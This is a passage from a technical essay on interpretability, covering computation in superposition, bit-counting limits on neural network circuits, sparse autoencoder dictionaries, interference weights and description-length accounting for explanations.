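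Simple counting fails if networks are allowed to make mistakes, as real ones do, because two lists that disagree on only one input can share the same weights with a single error. Suppose a network may be wrong on up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs, with $\varepsilon$ below one half. Adler and Shavit consider only lists that disagree with each other on more than a fraction $2\varepsilon$ of inputs. If two such lists shared weights, the network would be wrong for at least one of them on every input where they disagree. The two error rates would then add up to more than $2\varepsilon$, so at least one would exceed $\varepsilon$. Each list therefore still needs its own weights, and there are enough such lists to keep the bound of order $m' \log m'$.

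The error allowance applies only to inputs in which exactly one of the chosen pairs is present. Shi and colleagues explain that without this restriction, a network could have a low error rate without computing anything. If the task is to compute 10,000 ANDs of a thousand features, only 2% of all possible pairs are on the list, so a network that always output "no" would be right on 98% of two-feature inputs.

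The network would also need fewer bits if it could output its ANDs in any order. For the Gemma layer, the number needed would fall from 39 bits per AND to about 17. If errors are allowed as well, Adler and Shavit prove only that the number of bits grows at least in proportion to $m'$. They accept that their main bound may be too strict for tasks where order doesn't matter. In a deep network, though, later layers have to process each signal according to what it represents, so some fixed arrangement seems necessary.

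The bound applies to the whole family of lists, but particular lists can take far fewer bits to specify. The all-pairs task is an extreme example, because it includes every pair and so leaves no selection to specify. A list with a simple pattern could also take few bits. The limit therefore applies to independent computations, those that can't be predicted from one another.

### A construction that nearly reaches the limit

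Adler and Shavit also describe a network that computes any list of $m'$ ANDs without error, using $O(\sqrt{m'}\log m')$ neurons and a constant number of layers. This number of neurons is within a factor of $\sqrt{\log m'}$ of their lower bound.

Each input feature has a code, a small random set of neurons that all switch on when the feature is present. The network recovers a feature by averaging over its code. The average is 1 for a present feature and close to 0 for an absent one, and a threshold at one half sets the near-zero averages to 0. Each AND on the list also has a random set of neurons, called an output channel. The network sends both inputs of the AND to this channel, where a bias of −1 keeps the neurons off unless both inputs are present. It then averages over the channel, removes the noise and writes the result into a new code for the next layer.

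Written out in full, this would need matrices with a row or column for every feature, far larger than the network. But two such matrices in a row, one that expands the code and one that compresses it again, multiply together into a single $n \times n$ matrix. Only the product has to be stored. (Researchers who build dictionaries do the reverse.)

Output channels work well if each input feature appears in few ANDs. If a feature appears in very many, its channels overlap too much, and the construction switches to one closer to Hänni and colleagues' construction, which gives each input one reusable code.

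The construction's main weakness is that it allows few features to be active at once. The basic version allows two, and allowing $v$ requires the width to grow by a factor of order $v2^v\log m$. With ten active features, $v2^v$ is 10,240. Gemma Scope 2's dictionaries use between 10 and 150 latents per token, so the construction doesn't show how a language model of realistic size could work.

For deep networks, Hänni and colleagues have a different scheme with a lower capacity, which lets a network of width $n$ imitate a circuit of width about $n^{1.5}$. It alternates layers that compute with layers that clean up the accumulated error. The cleanup is necessary because a network can't always compute with a feature, even when the feature can be read from its activations. They prove that for some pairs of features, a simple threshold can separate "present" from "absent" for each feature, but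 no MLP layer can make their AND separable. This happens when the gap between "present" and "absent" is too small.

Researchers haven't fully settled why one scheme reaches nearly $n^2$ and the other $n^{1.5}$. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) links the higher figure to thresholding after each stage, which stops errors from building up. Shi and colleagues object that exact outputs can't be the whole explanation, because the schemes also solve different tasks under different conditions.

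### Fitting many small networks into one

*Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) extends the idea from AND gates to small neural networks, each doing an arbitrary task. The goal is to fit $T$ of these circuits, each with $d$ neurons per layer, into one large network with $D$ neurons per layer. Together the circuits have $Td$ neurons per layer, which is more than $D$, so they have to share neurons. The construction copies each circuit neuron onto several neurons of the large network, and each neuron of the large network holds copies from many circuits. To read a circuit neuron, one averages its copies. This works only if the number of circuits active on any one input, $z$, is small.

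Some of the original mathematics was wrong. The errors would have grown too fast from layer to layer. A corrected version followed in June 2025, with a revised construction and the limit

$$T < \frac{D^2}{z^2d^2},$$

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

With $D$ = 10,000, $d$ = 10 and $z$ = 10, this gives 10,000 circuits. Without superposition, each circuit would need ten neurons of its own, so only 1,000 circuits would fit. According to the corrected version, a network that only had to store features, without computing with them, could hold $e^{D/(8zd)}/d$ circuits' worth. This formula matches the storage condition derived earlier, with $zd$ features active at once. The table shows what happens as the network becomes wider.

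| Width $D$ | Circuits with their own neurons | Circuits computed in superposition, at most | Circuits' worth of features stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 27,000 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 40,000 | 7 billion |
| 40,000 | 4,000 | 160,000 | 5 × 10²⁰ |

The figures for computing are optimistic. The full condition is that $z^2d^2\,T\ln T/D^2$ must be small. At a width of 10,000, the extra factor of $\ln T$ alone reduces the limit from 10,000 circuits to about 1,400, and at that point the worst errors are still as large as the signal. Keeping the errors smaller than the signal requires fewer circuits, perhaps fewer than the 1,000 that fit without superposition.

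Computing features is harder than storing them because the weights of an inactive circuit are still part of the large network. The circuit's activations are zero, but its weights process any noise that reaches them. The resulting error builds up in two stages.

1. In the first layer, the $z$ active circuits leak into idle circuits that share neurons with them. If an active circuit's signal has size 1, the average squared leak into another circuit is about $d/D$. Each idle circuit therefore receives a squared error of about $zd/D$.
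2. In the next layer, the idle circuits' weights act on this noise, and part of the result leaks back into the active circuits. Again the leak is about $d/D$ from each idle circuit. With about $T$ idle circuits, the squared error is

$$T \times \frac{zd}{D} \times \frac{d}{D} = \frac{zTd^2}{D^2}.$$

For 10,000 circuits in the example, this is 0.1, so the typical error is about a third of the signal. Each further layer adds about the same amount. An experiment with only one layer will not detect this error, because noise has to pass through an idle circuit before it can come back.

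The error growth is limited only because the design blocks most of the noise. Small disturbances in idle circuits stay below the ReLU's threshold, so they aren't passed on. Without this threshold, the error would be multiplied by about $\sqrt{Td/D}$ at every layer, which is more than threefold here.

Bushnaq and Mendel conclude that there is "no superposition in parameter space". A network can represent more features than it has dimensions, but it can't carry out more independent operations than it has weights. As in the counting argument, the reason is that every operation takes some number of bits to specify, and only the weights can store those bits. In their construction, the large network's weights are a sum of contributions from the small networks, which has encouraged researchers to look for such parts in trained weights. Their conclusion also raises the question of why a written explanation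 of a network should need more numbers than the network has weights.

*Ping pong computation in superposition* (Gibson, 2025) illustrates the limit with a noise-free construction. It assumes that exactly one circuit is active. The network's neurons are divided into blocks, and each circuit has its own ordered pair of blocks. Data moves back and forth between the two, while a large negative bias silences every other block. With 100 blocks, there are 10,000 ordered pairs, so the network can hold about 10,000 circuits, although only 100 would fit side by side. The circuits share neurons, but the weights that connect one particular block to another belong to only one circuit.

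Gibson is sceptical of constructions that tolerate noise in the middle layers, because networks can greatly amplify small errors and the constants in the formulas get worse. He prefers concrete numbers to growth rates.

### A test by hand

In December 2025 the researchers behind the corrected construction set a network's weights by hand so that it contained many small circuits. Each circuit rotates a two-dimensional vector by its own fixed angle at each layer if a switch is on. A circuit uses four neurons per layer, two for the vector and two for the switch. The network had 1,000 neurons per layer, enough for 250 circuits that share no neurons. The researchers fitted in 557, the most that their method of allocating neurons allowed.

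A circuit that always guessed the average would have an error of 1, so any error below 1 counts as some success. With one circuit active, the average error stayed below 1 for the first four of five rotations. With two or three active, it stayed below 1 for the first three. All 557 circuits had errors below 1 for the first two rotations when one was active, but only for the first rotation when two were active. With three active, at least one circuit did no better on the first rotation than guessing the average.

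The errors also grew faster than predicted once they became large. Noise that should have stayed below the ReLU's barrier began to switch on neurons in idle circuits, which produced more noise and switched on more neurons. The researchers call this a "seizure". In a later discussion, one of them said that the construction works as predicted when

$$T\left(\frac{d}{D}\right)^2 < 0.004.$$

For 557 circuits the left-hand side is 0.0089, more than twice the limit.

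This condition shows how wide a network has to be before superposition is any use. Without superposition the network holds $D/d$ circuits. With it, the limit is $0.004\,(D/d)^2$. The second number is larger only if

$$D > 250d.$$

For four-neuron circuits, the break-even width is 1,000 neurons, the same as the test network's, so superposition gains nothing there if the errors have to stay under control. At 10,000 neurons, superposition would allow 25,000 circuits instead of 2,500, and at 100,000 it would allow a hundred times as many. Circuits with 100 neurons per layer would need a width of 25,000 to break even.

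The circuits have $Td^2$ weights per layer and the large network has $D^2$, so the condition also means that at most 0.4% of the network's capacity in weights goes to useful computation. This is far below one operation per weight, but it applies to one general-purpose design, tested with at most three circuits active and at a size where the theory's growth rates had barely begun to matter. The researchers expect that extra layers for removing errors would help.

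### Do trained networks compute in superposition?

All of these constructions use hand-chosen weights. They don't show whether training would find similar weights, and even very small networks have proved difficult to interpret.

In early 2025 Braun and colleagues introduced a toy model that had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse input features with only 50 neurons. The obvious approach is to give 50 features a neuron each and ignore the rest. An ignored feature adds an average squared error of 1/6 when it is active, so the average over all features is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had a lower error, which looked like computation in superposition.

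Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, which they first posted in June 2025, found another explanation. The model placed its 100 features in random, slightly overlapping directions and added the input directly to the output. The overlaps mixed a little of each feature into the targets for the others. The 50 neurons were in effect learning

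$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx,$$

where the matrix $M$ describes the unintended mixing. When the researchers removed $M$, the network no longer beat the obvious approach. When they took a network trained with mixing and continued its training without it, the advantage disappeared at once. The advantage also became larger as they increased the mixing, up to a point. The network had apparently found a good way to approximate the mixing, with no need to compute 100 separate functions. (They have not fully worked out how it does so, hence the "probably".)

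A year later, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) got a different result in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. Heimersheim had also worked on the earlier negative result. They removed the mixing and trained the network to minimise the fourth power of the error instead of its square. While the network computed only half of the features with squared error, it now computed all 100 about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than that of the obvious approach.

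A made-up example shows why the loss makes such a difference. Suppose a network that ignores half of the features has an error of 1 on those and 0 on the rest, while a network that shares neurons among all the features has an error of 0.75 on each. Ignoring features gives the lower mean squared error (0.5 versus 0.56), but sharing neurons gives the lower mean fourth-power error (0.32 versus 0.5). Higher powers give more weight to large errors, such as those on the ignored features.

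The trained network resembles the theoretical constructions. Each feature activates a set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. To test whether these sets work as codes, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations produced by one feature onto the neurons of another. The output switched to the other feature in every pair they tried. The list of sets and three other numbers are enough to describe a network whose loss is only 13% higher than the original's.

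This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition. But the network has only one layer, so it avoids the main problem in deeper networks, which is noise returning through idle circuits. Language models are also trained on a different loss from both of these, based on the probability they give to the correct next token. I wouldn't infer from either result which solution language-model training favours.

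Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which other small networks, trained on lists of ANDs, developed output channels like those of Adler and Shavit. But in *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks on the all-pairs task and found dense circuits, unlike the sparse connections in the proofs.

There is no such evidence for language models yet. LessWrong's *Comp-In-Sup* overview still defines the field as the study of "how (and if)" networks compute with features in superposition. The proofs mostly cover unrelated computations on features that are either present or absent, with few active at once. Language models have features of varying strength, and much of the knowledge they store overlaps. The researchers who tested the rotations suggest that a model might not need separate circuits for "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "the capital of France is Paris", because both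 lead to the same answer and could share neurons.

One of those researchers has also described very early results from splitting the weights of models such as GPT-2 Small into simple parts. Layers rarely seemed to have more parts than neurons, let alone the square of the number of neurons. He doubts that any current model has close to one circuit per weight. If this holds in larger models, they may perform far fewer separate computations than the theory permits, however many features their activations can store.

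## If the computation fits in the weights, why does writing it out take more room?

A feature dictionary is often larger than the model it explains, even though it lists only features and not their connections. If every operation in a network takes some number of bits to specify, and only the weights can store those bits, a list of all the operations should fit in the space the weights take up. The dictionary can be larger because nearly all of its space holds the coordinates of each feature's direction. Most of those coordinates can be worked out from the weights, though this takes a lot of computation.

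### Wiring and coordinates

Some rough arithmetic, which is an illustration and not a published result, shows why writing out the computation takes more room. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and 1,000 inputs, and therefore a million weights. It receives 100,000 features in superposition and computes 100,000 new ones, each the AND of two of the original features.

Naming a new feature's two inputs is enough to specify it. Picking out one of 100,000 features takes $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits, so naming two takes about 33 bits. The layer's wiring, the list of which inputs each feature combines, takes about 3.3 million bits. (Adler and Shavit's formula for the number of possible wirings gives 3.2 million, because it counts "A and B" and "B and A" as the same feature.) A dictionary instead gives each new feature a direction with 1,000 coordinates.

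| Description | Size | Bits, at 16 per number |
|---|---|---|
| The layer's weights | 1 million numbers | 16 million |
| The wiring | 200,000 names | 3.3 million |
| One direction for each new feature | 100 million numbers | 1.6 billion |

The wiring fits into the weights with room to spare, while the directions take a hundred times as much space as the weights. In general, $m$ directions in $d$ dimensions take $md$ numbers and a square layer has $d^2$ weights, so the ratio is

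$$\frac{md}{d^2} = \frac{m}{d}.$$

A list of feature directions is therefore larger than the layer whenever there are more features than dimensions, a condition called superposition. The extra size doesn't indicate how complicated the computation is.

The wiring takes this few bits to describe only because each feature has two inputs. With ten freely chosen inputs per feature, describing it would take 14.4 million bits, nearly filling the weights before recording how strongly each input counts. The layer also might not be able to compute all these features accurately, even with enough bits. The known constructions would probably need a wider layer.

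Gemma 3 1B has about a billion weights and its largest dictionaries have about a million latents each, so there are roughly 950 weights per latent. But each of these dictionaries stores 2,304 numbers per latent, which makes it 2.4 times as large as the model. At 16 bits per number, that takes 4.8 gigabytes. If each latent were an AND of two others, recording which two would take only 39 bits per latent, or about 5 megabytes in all.

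### How much information the coordinates contain

In a network built by hand, the coordinates may contain almost no information. Adler and Shavit's simplest example is a network that only has to rearrange its $m$ features into a given order. It does so with a single matrix, followed by some steps that remove noise:

$$T = CPD$$

Here $D$ reads the features from their random codes, $P$ rearranges the features, and $C$, a table of zeros and ones, writes them back into codes. $D$ can be computed from $C$ with a simple formula. A designer can generate $C$ from a seed, a short number that starts a random number generator, and try another seed if the first gives an unlucky set of codes. The seed, the rearrangement and a few lines of code then describe $T$ completely. For 100,000 features, the rearrangement takes 1.5 million bits. If the network is 5,000 neurons wide, $T$ has 25 million weights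 and $C$ has 500 million entries, but the description doesn't need to list them because the code can compute them from the seed and the rearrangement.

The same holds for the large network in *Circuits in Superposition*, which one can rebuild from the small networks and a seed for the random matrices that combine them.

A trained network has no such list of random codes to regenerate, so we need a more general measure of how much information its feature directions contain. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the standard one, Kolmogorov complexity. Many programs print a given string $x$ and then stop, and the length of the shortest one is the string's Kolmogorov complexity, $K(x)$. It is tiny for "01" repeated a million times, but almost certainly about a million bits for the record of a million coin tosses. The choice of programming language changes $K$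 by at most a constant that doesn't depend on $x$. The conditional complexity $K(x \mid y)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ when given $y$.

Processing a string can't add much to its complexity. For any computable function $f$,

$$K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f) + c,$$

because one can always describe $x$, describe $f$ and then run it. A dictionary is the output of a training procedure applied to a model and some text, so the same reasoning gives

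$$K(\text{dictionary} \mid \text{model, text}) \le K(\text{training procedure}) + c.$$

The training procedure consists of code, settings and a random seed, which take up very little space compared with 4.8 gigabytes. (This assumes that one can repeat the training run exactly.)

The text is a bigger complication, because even at two bits per token, the 16 billion tokens used to train each of the widest dictionaries in Google's previous suite take 32 billion bits, not far below the 39 billion in the running example's dictionary. A researcher who had only the model could instead use it to generate text from a seed and train a dictionary on that text. This dictionary would be somewhat different, but it could be described briefly to anyone who had the model.

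Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so a short description may be of little practical use. Random codes are an extreme case. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure random number generator looks almost completely random to anyone who lacks the seed and has only a realistic amount of computing power. Someone who received only the 500 million entries of $C$ could compress them somewhat, because most are zeros, but couldn't recover the seed. For a trained dictionary, the short description is in effect an instruction to repeat the training, which takes just as much computing power the second time.

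This is also why a description can be useful even if it adds no information. Finzi and colleagues give the example of Conway's Game of Life, in which a few rules update a grid of cells. The rules determine everything that happens, so an observer with unlimited computing power would need only the rules to simulate the grid. An observer with less computing power can predict more by learning which objects appear and how they move, although a catalogue of those objects is longer than the rules. A feature dictionary may be useful in the same way, if its latents match what the network uses.

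### A network is a complete description of itself

The weights of a network and a short program that runs them are together a complete description of its behaviour, since they give the right output for every input. The shortest complete description can't be longer than that. For a network with $N$ weights of 16 bits each,

$$K(\text{behaviour}) \le 16N + c.$$

The weights of Gemma 3 1B take up about 2 gigabytes. The dictionary takes up more than twice as much space, and it covers only one point in the model. The weights already specify the model's computation, so if a complete account takes up more space than they do, the extra length comes from its format.

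The shortest description may also be much shorter than the weights. An untrained network with a billion random weights can be described with just a seed and some code. For trained networks, Finzi and colleagues warn that counting the stored weights can greatly overestimate the information in them, especially when a large model has learned from relatively little data. They prefer to encode the training process. One of their estimates is the area under the training-loss curve above its final value, which is the number of extra bits needed to encode the training text using the earlier versions of the model instead of the final one.

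Nobody can find the true minimum, because no program can compute $K$ in general. By Chaitin's incompleteness theorem, any given formal system also has a limit above which it can't be used to prove a lower bound on a particular string's complexity. Finzi and colleagues note that this limit is often no more than a few thousand bits. So although we can prove that a network has a short description by producing one, we can't prove that a particular large network lacks one. Adler and Shavit's lower bound is consistent with this because it isn't a claim about any particular network.

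### Connections between features

A list of directions still leaves out the wiring. The obvious way to recover it is to calculate how strongly each feature in one layer affects each feature in the next. If the first feature writes to the residual stream along $u_i$ and the second reads along $e_j$, the direct connection between them has strength

$$V_{ji} = e_j \cdot u_i.$$

Researchers call this a virtual weight, because the network never stores it. Two layers with $m$ features each have $m^2$ virtual weights between them, so 100,000 features per layer give 10 billion. Two of Gemma 3 1B's largest dictionaries have 1.1 trillion between them, about a thousand times the number of weights in the model.

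Nearly all of these connections are accidental. Each of the 100,000 new features in the imaginary layer above has two inputs, so only 200,000 of the 10 billion possible connections, or one in 50,000, are real. If unrelated directions overlap at random, the accidental weights will typically be about $1/\sqrt{1{,}000} \approx 0.03$ in size, and the largest will reach about 0.2. A real connection weaker than that would be hard to pick out by its size.

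Olah, Turner and Conerly of Anthropic studied these accidental connections in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025). They argue that if features are in superposition, the weights between them must be too. Even a perfect dictionary therefore leaves many of what they call interference weights, virtual weights that exist only because features share dimensions.

Their first toy model passes 100 features through 20 dimensions and is trained to reproduce them, so it only needs connections from each feature to itself. When they trained two copies from different random starting points, the needed weights were large and positive in both, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. Their second toy model passes 128 features through 16 dimensions to imitate a sparse set of connections, about 205 on average. It is more realistic because its needed and interference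 weights overlap in size. Its two weight matrices together have 4,096 entries, and its table of virtual weights has 16,384.

Olah and colleagues propose two ways to define an interference weight. The first defines interference as the difference between the virtual weights and the ideal weights of a larger network that doesn't need superposition. The second defines a virtual weight as interference if removing it alone doesn't raise the loss. Both are impractical for large models. Anthropic was training dictionaries with tens of millions of latents, and Olah and colleagues worried that it might eventually need billions, which would mean around $10^{18}$ virtual weights. Avoiding this problem was a major reason Anthropic developed attribution graphs, which each trace a single prompt. If 50 latents are active at each of two layers, a graph has at most 2,500 direct connections between them at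 one token.

### An experiment with every connection written out

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) wrote out all the virtual weights of a one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 latents and calculated every weight between tokens, positions, latents and predictions. This gave 331 million weights, over a hundred times the model's parameter count. The largest group, with 105 million weights, describes how strongly each token or position attends to every other in each of the four attention heads. These weights reproduce the model exactly only when combined with the transcoder's errors, which remain unexplained.

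The size again comes from the format. The model and the transcoder together contain only about 5 million numbers, which determine all 331 million virtual weights.

One of these weights shows clear interference. When the model has read most of the word ACETYLCHOLINE and the latest token is "IN", the largest virtual weight from that token to a prediction favours "utions". In the training text, "utions" never follows "IN", so the weight can only make predictions worse. It has little effect because other parts of the model outweigh it.

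Turner and colleagues gave each weight an effectiveness score, which estimates how much the model's predictions would change without it, and removed the lowest-scoring weights first.

| Virtual weights kept | Number kept | Compared with the model | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 63× | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 34× | 0.01 |
| 15% | 50 million | 17× | 0.07 |
| 1% | 3.3 million | 1.1× | Large |

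Removing 70% of the weights does little harm relative to the original loss of 3.38 nats. But pruning to about as many virtual weights as the original model has parameters made performance collapse.

A better score might not help much. Turner and colleagues also measured helpfulness, the rise in loss when a weight is removed, for a random sample of 7,765 weights, and found that 47.6% were helpful on average. If the sample is representative, the table has about 158 million helpful weights, far more than the model has parameters. Many of them help very little, and some have effects too close to zero to be sure they help at all. Preserving 90% of the total helpfulness would take an estimated 8 million weights, or 2.4% of the table, but preserving 99% would take 45 million. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many at once may do more or less damage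 than that sum.

Interference therefore accounts for only part of the excess. Turner and colleagues suspect that the rest comes from describing the model with the wrong features. If many tokens affect a latent because they are all French, for instance, the table needs a weight for each token, whereas a "French" feature would need only one. Their transcoder also had some polysemantic latents. So the number of helpful virtual weights doesn't show that the model performs more separate operations than the limits from counting bits allow.

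### Whether a faithful explanation may leave them out

The directions in the three-feature network from the beginning give nine virtual weights. Each feature has a weight of 1 to itself and −0.5 to each of the other two. The six negative weights are interference, and without them the network would copy its input.

If at most one feature is active, removing the interference weights changes nothing. If features 1 and 2 are both active at full strength, the cleaned-up version outputs (1, 1, 0), while the network outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0). When each feature is independently active 1% of the time, the two versions disagree on only about 3 inputs in 10,000. But on those inputs the cleaned-up version is right and the network is wrong, so the cleaned-up version is a poor guide to when the network fails.

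In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in a trained network. Their method learns to rank a model's parts so that keeping only the top k, for any k, gives as low a loss as possible. They applied it to their own copy of the 128-feature toy model. When they set a suitable number of the lowest-ranked virtual weights to zero, the loss fell below that of the full model. This is a success if the goal is to recover the task the network was trained on, but the pruned model is an incomplete explanation of the network because it leaves out some of its mistakes. The improvement would have been counted as an error if the pruned model had been compared with the network's own outputs.

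The right standard depends on the purpose of the explanation. Olah and colleagues think researchers can quite likely ignore interference weights when they study alignment, or at least that these weights matter much less than the real ones. They say this claim needs serious scrutiny, and that whether anyone can analyse a whole model at once may depend on it. They argue that training doesn't select for interference weights, since these don't reduce the loss. A deliberate strategy that a model had learned would presumably be in the weights that do reduce it.

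I find this plausible for learned strategies, but it doesn't cover everything that can go wrong. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail. An attacker could choose exactly the rare combinations on which the cleaned-up account is wrong. To show that a model is safe on all inputs, we would therefore have to account for the interference weights, or at least put a limit on their combined effect.

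*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that interference between overlapping features can strengthen the signal when the features are correlated. Suppose two features always appear together at equal strength. They can share one direction with a squared length of 0.5, so that each feature contributes 0.5 to its own reading and 0.5 to the other's. Both readings are correct, and the squared weights add up to half the total for two separate directions of length 1. Training methods that penalise large weights tend to favour this arrangement. Removing the weights between the two features would halve both readings, so a researcher can't treat a virtual weight as noise just because it connects two different features.

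## Does a large dictionary compress anything?

A dictionary larger than the network it explains can still compress the network's activations, but not the network itself. The network produces new activations for every token it processes, so over enough text a large dictionary can shorten the record of them, though by much less than the simplest comparison suggests.

### Paying once for the dictionary

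The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, is to choose the model that gives the shortest complete description of the data. In its two-part form, which *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) sets out, the length of data $D$ described with a model $M$ is

$$L(D; M) = L(M) + L(D \mid M).$$

The first part is the length of the model's description, and the second is the length of the data's description for someone who already has the model.

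Suppose a weather station sends a 100-bit report every hour, and only four different reports ever occur. Sending $n$ reports in full takes $100n$ bits. The station could instead send a numbered list of the four reports once, then a 2-bit number every hour. That takes $400 + 2n$ bits, which is fewer from the fifth report onwards. For 1,000 reports, it takes 2,400 bits instead of 100,000. But if all 1,000 reports were different, the list alone would take 100,000 bits and the numbers another 10 bits each, so sending the reports in full would take fewer bits.

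A sparse autoencoder fits this scheme. Its decoder is the list, and the message for each token consists of the active latents and their strengths. The receiver doesn't need the encoder, because only the sender has to find the latents.

For the widest Gemma 3 1B dictionary, with $2^{20}$ latents, suppose 50 are active on a token. Naming them takes

$$\log_2 \binom{2^{20}}{50} \approx 786 \text{ bits},$$

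and 8 bits for each strength adds 400, for a total of 1,186. The raw activation has 1,152 numbers, which take 9,216 bits at the same precision. The message is therefore almost eight times shorter. *BitSparse* (2026), a paper on storing sparse activations compactly, splits the cost in the same way, into the positions of the nonzero entries and their values. It also proves that the total can only fall if some entries are more common than others or tend to occur together.

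The decoder has 1.2 billion numbers. The usual charge for a stored model, as in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, which here comes to 9.66 billion bits. Each token saves 8,030 bits, so the decoder repays its cost after

$$\frac{9.66 \times 10^9}{9{,}216 - 1{,}186} \approx 1.2 \text{ million tokens}.$$

That is very little text for a language model. The decoder would add 0.6 bits per token if spread over the 16 billion tokens used to train each of the widest dictionaries in Google's previous suite.

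The sender can also avoid sending a decoder by using prequential coding, in which both sides train the same decoder on the data already sent. Early messages are then longer because the decoder is still poorly trained, and these extra bits take the place of the bits needed to send its parameters. The number of bits a dictionary adds therefore depends on the coding scheme as well as on its parameter count.

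### A rival with the same error

The break-even figure makes the dictionary look better than it should, because it compares the autoencoder's approximate reconstruction of each activation with a raw list that is accurate to 8 bits per number. A receiver who can accept the autoencoder's errors could also accept a much rougher version of the raw list, which would take fewer bits.

The same problem affects some published compression ratios. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to shorten the internal messages that AI agents pass to one another. With four latents per position, it reports 128-fold compression relative to 512 numbers of 32 bits each. If 4 bits per number were precise enough for the task, the ratio would fall to 16, with no change to the autoencoder.

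Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded, gives the length of the best code for a given error. If a number follows a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$ and the acceptable average squared error is $\delta$, the shortest code takes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta}$$

bits on average. A number whose variance is below $\delta$ gets no bits, since guessing its average is already accurate enough. To code an activation, one applies the formula along each of 1,152 perpendicular directions and adds up the results.

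The table applies this to the running example. One pair of columns assumes that activations vary equally in every direction. The other assumes that half of the directions carry 90% of the variance, which is still fairly even for a trained network. The sparse code takes 1,186 bits throughout, assuming that 50 latents are enough to reach each error level.

| Share of variance lost | Dense code, equal variance | Tokens to repay the decoder | Dense code, unequal variance | Tokens to repay the decoder |
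|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,489 bits | 7.4 million | 2,065 bits | 11 million |
| 10% | 1,913 bits | 13 million | 1,489 bits | 32 million |
| 20% | 1,337 bits | 64 million | 913 bits | Never |

The eightfold saving has shrunk to about twofold at best. In the last row, the saving depends on the shape of the data, and when the variance is unequal, the dictionary compresses worse than the dense code however much text there is. The dense code also needs a description of its directions, but that takes only about a thousandth of the space of the decoder.

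These figures are limits, and a practical dense code would need somewhat more bits. The sparse code could also be shorter than 1,186 bits, because some latents are much more common than others. The table therefore doesn't establish which code is shorter for Gemma, but it shows that the comparison has to include the error.

### Choosing a dictionary by its description length

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, used this kind of accounting to choose between dictionaries. They call an autoencoder chosen this way an MDL-SAE.

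They start from a flaw in the usual criteria, a small error and few active latents, neither of which penalises width. A dictionary with one entry for every activation in the dataset would have an L0 of 1 and no error, but it would be a lookup table, from which nobody would learn how activations are built up from parts.

For a dictionary of $D$ latents, with $B$ bits for each strength, their simplest estimate of the message length is

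$$DL \lesssim L_0\,(B + \log_2 D).$$

Identifying each active latent takes slightly more bits in a wider dictionary. In the running example, the formula gives 50 × (8 + 20) = 1,400 bits. This is more than 1,186 because it includes bits for the order of the latents, which the receiver doesn't need. Doubling the width adds one bit per active latent, so it shortens the message if L0 falls from 50 to 48, which gives 48 × 29 = 1,392 bits.

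The formula leaves out the decoder. Ayonrinde and colleagues include it in their definition of description length, but argue that it can be ignored with enough data, because its size is fixed while the total length of the messages grows with the dataset. That is reasonable for comparing a dictionary with none, but less so for comparing two wide dictionaries. The doubling above saves 8 bits per token but adds 9.66 billion bits of decoder, so it shortens the total description only after 1.2 billion tokens.

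The full procedure for choosing a dictionary is as follows:

1. Set the largest acceptable error, either in rebuilding the activation or in the model's predictions when it runs on the rebuilt version.
2. Train autoencoders of different widths and sparsities that all stay within that error.
3. Round the latent strengths as coarsely as the error limit permits.
4. Work out the description length from how often each latent takes each rounded value.
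5. Choose the autoencoder with the shortest description.

### Why the latents must make sense separately

A short description need not be a readable one. A nonlinear decoder might allow much shorter messages, much as a zip file is shorter than the text inside it, but a reader could not interpret one part of the message without the rest. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement, independent additivity. If $e$ is the explanation of a set of latent activations $z_i$, then

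$$e\Big(\sum_i z_i\Big) \approx \sum_i e(z_i).$$

The explanation of several latents together has to be the sum of their separate explanations. Otherwise, a reader would have to consider combinations of latents, and a dictionary of $2^{20}$ latents has about 550 billion pairs alone.

Ordinary autoencoders meet the independent additivity requirement because their decoders add up directions. A raw list of activations also meets it, as Ayonrinde and colleagues note, although they describe raw activations as too entangled to interpret. The requirement rules out decoders that mix latents in complicated ways, but it doesn't show that any one latent has a clear meaning.

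The requirement also affects the counting, because each latent now has to have its own separate charge. This is what lets description length discourage some kinds of feature splitting. Suppose two properties, A and B, each appear on 10% of inputs. A dictionary can have one latent for each, or split them into three that never occur together: "A only", "B only" and "both". Splitting always lowers L0. Its effect on description length depends on how often A and B coincide:

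| How often A and B appear together | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (unrelated) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 8% of inputs (strongly related) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

When the properties are unrelated, the extra latent makes the description slightly longer. When they usually coincide, "both" is common enough to deserve its own entry. (The two dictionaries carry exactly the same information, so the difference comes entirely from charging for latents one at a time.)

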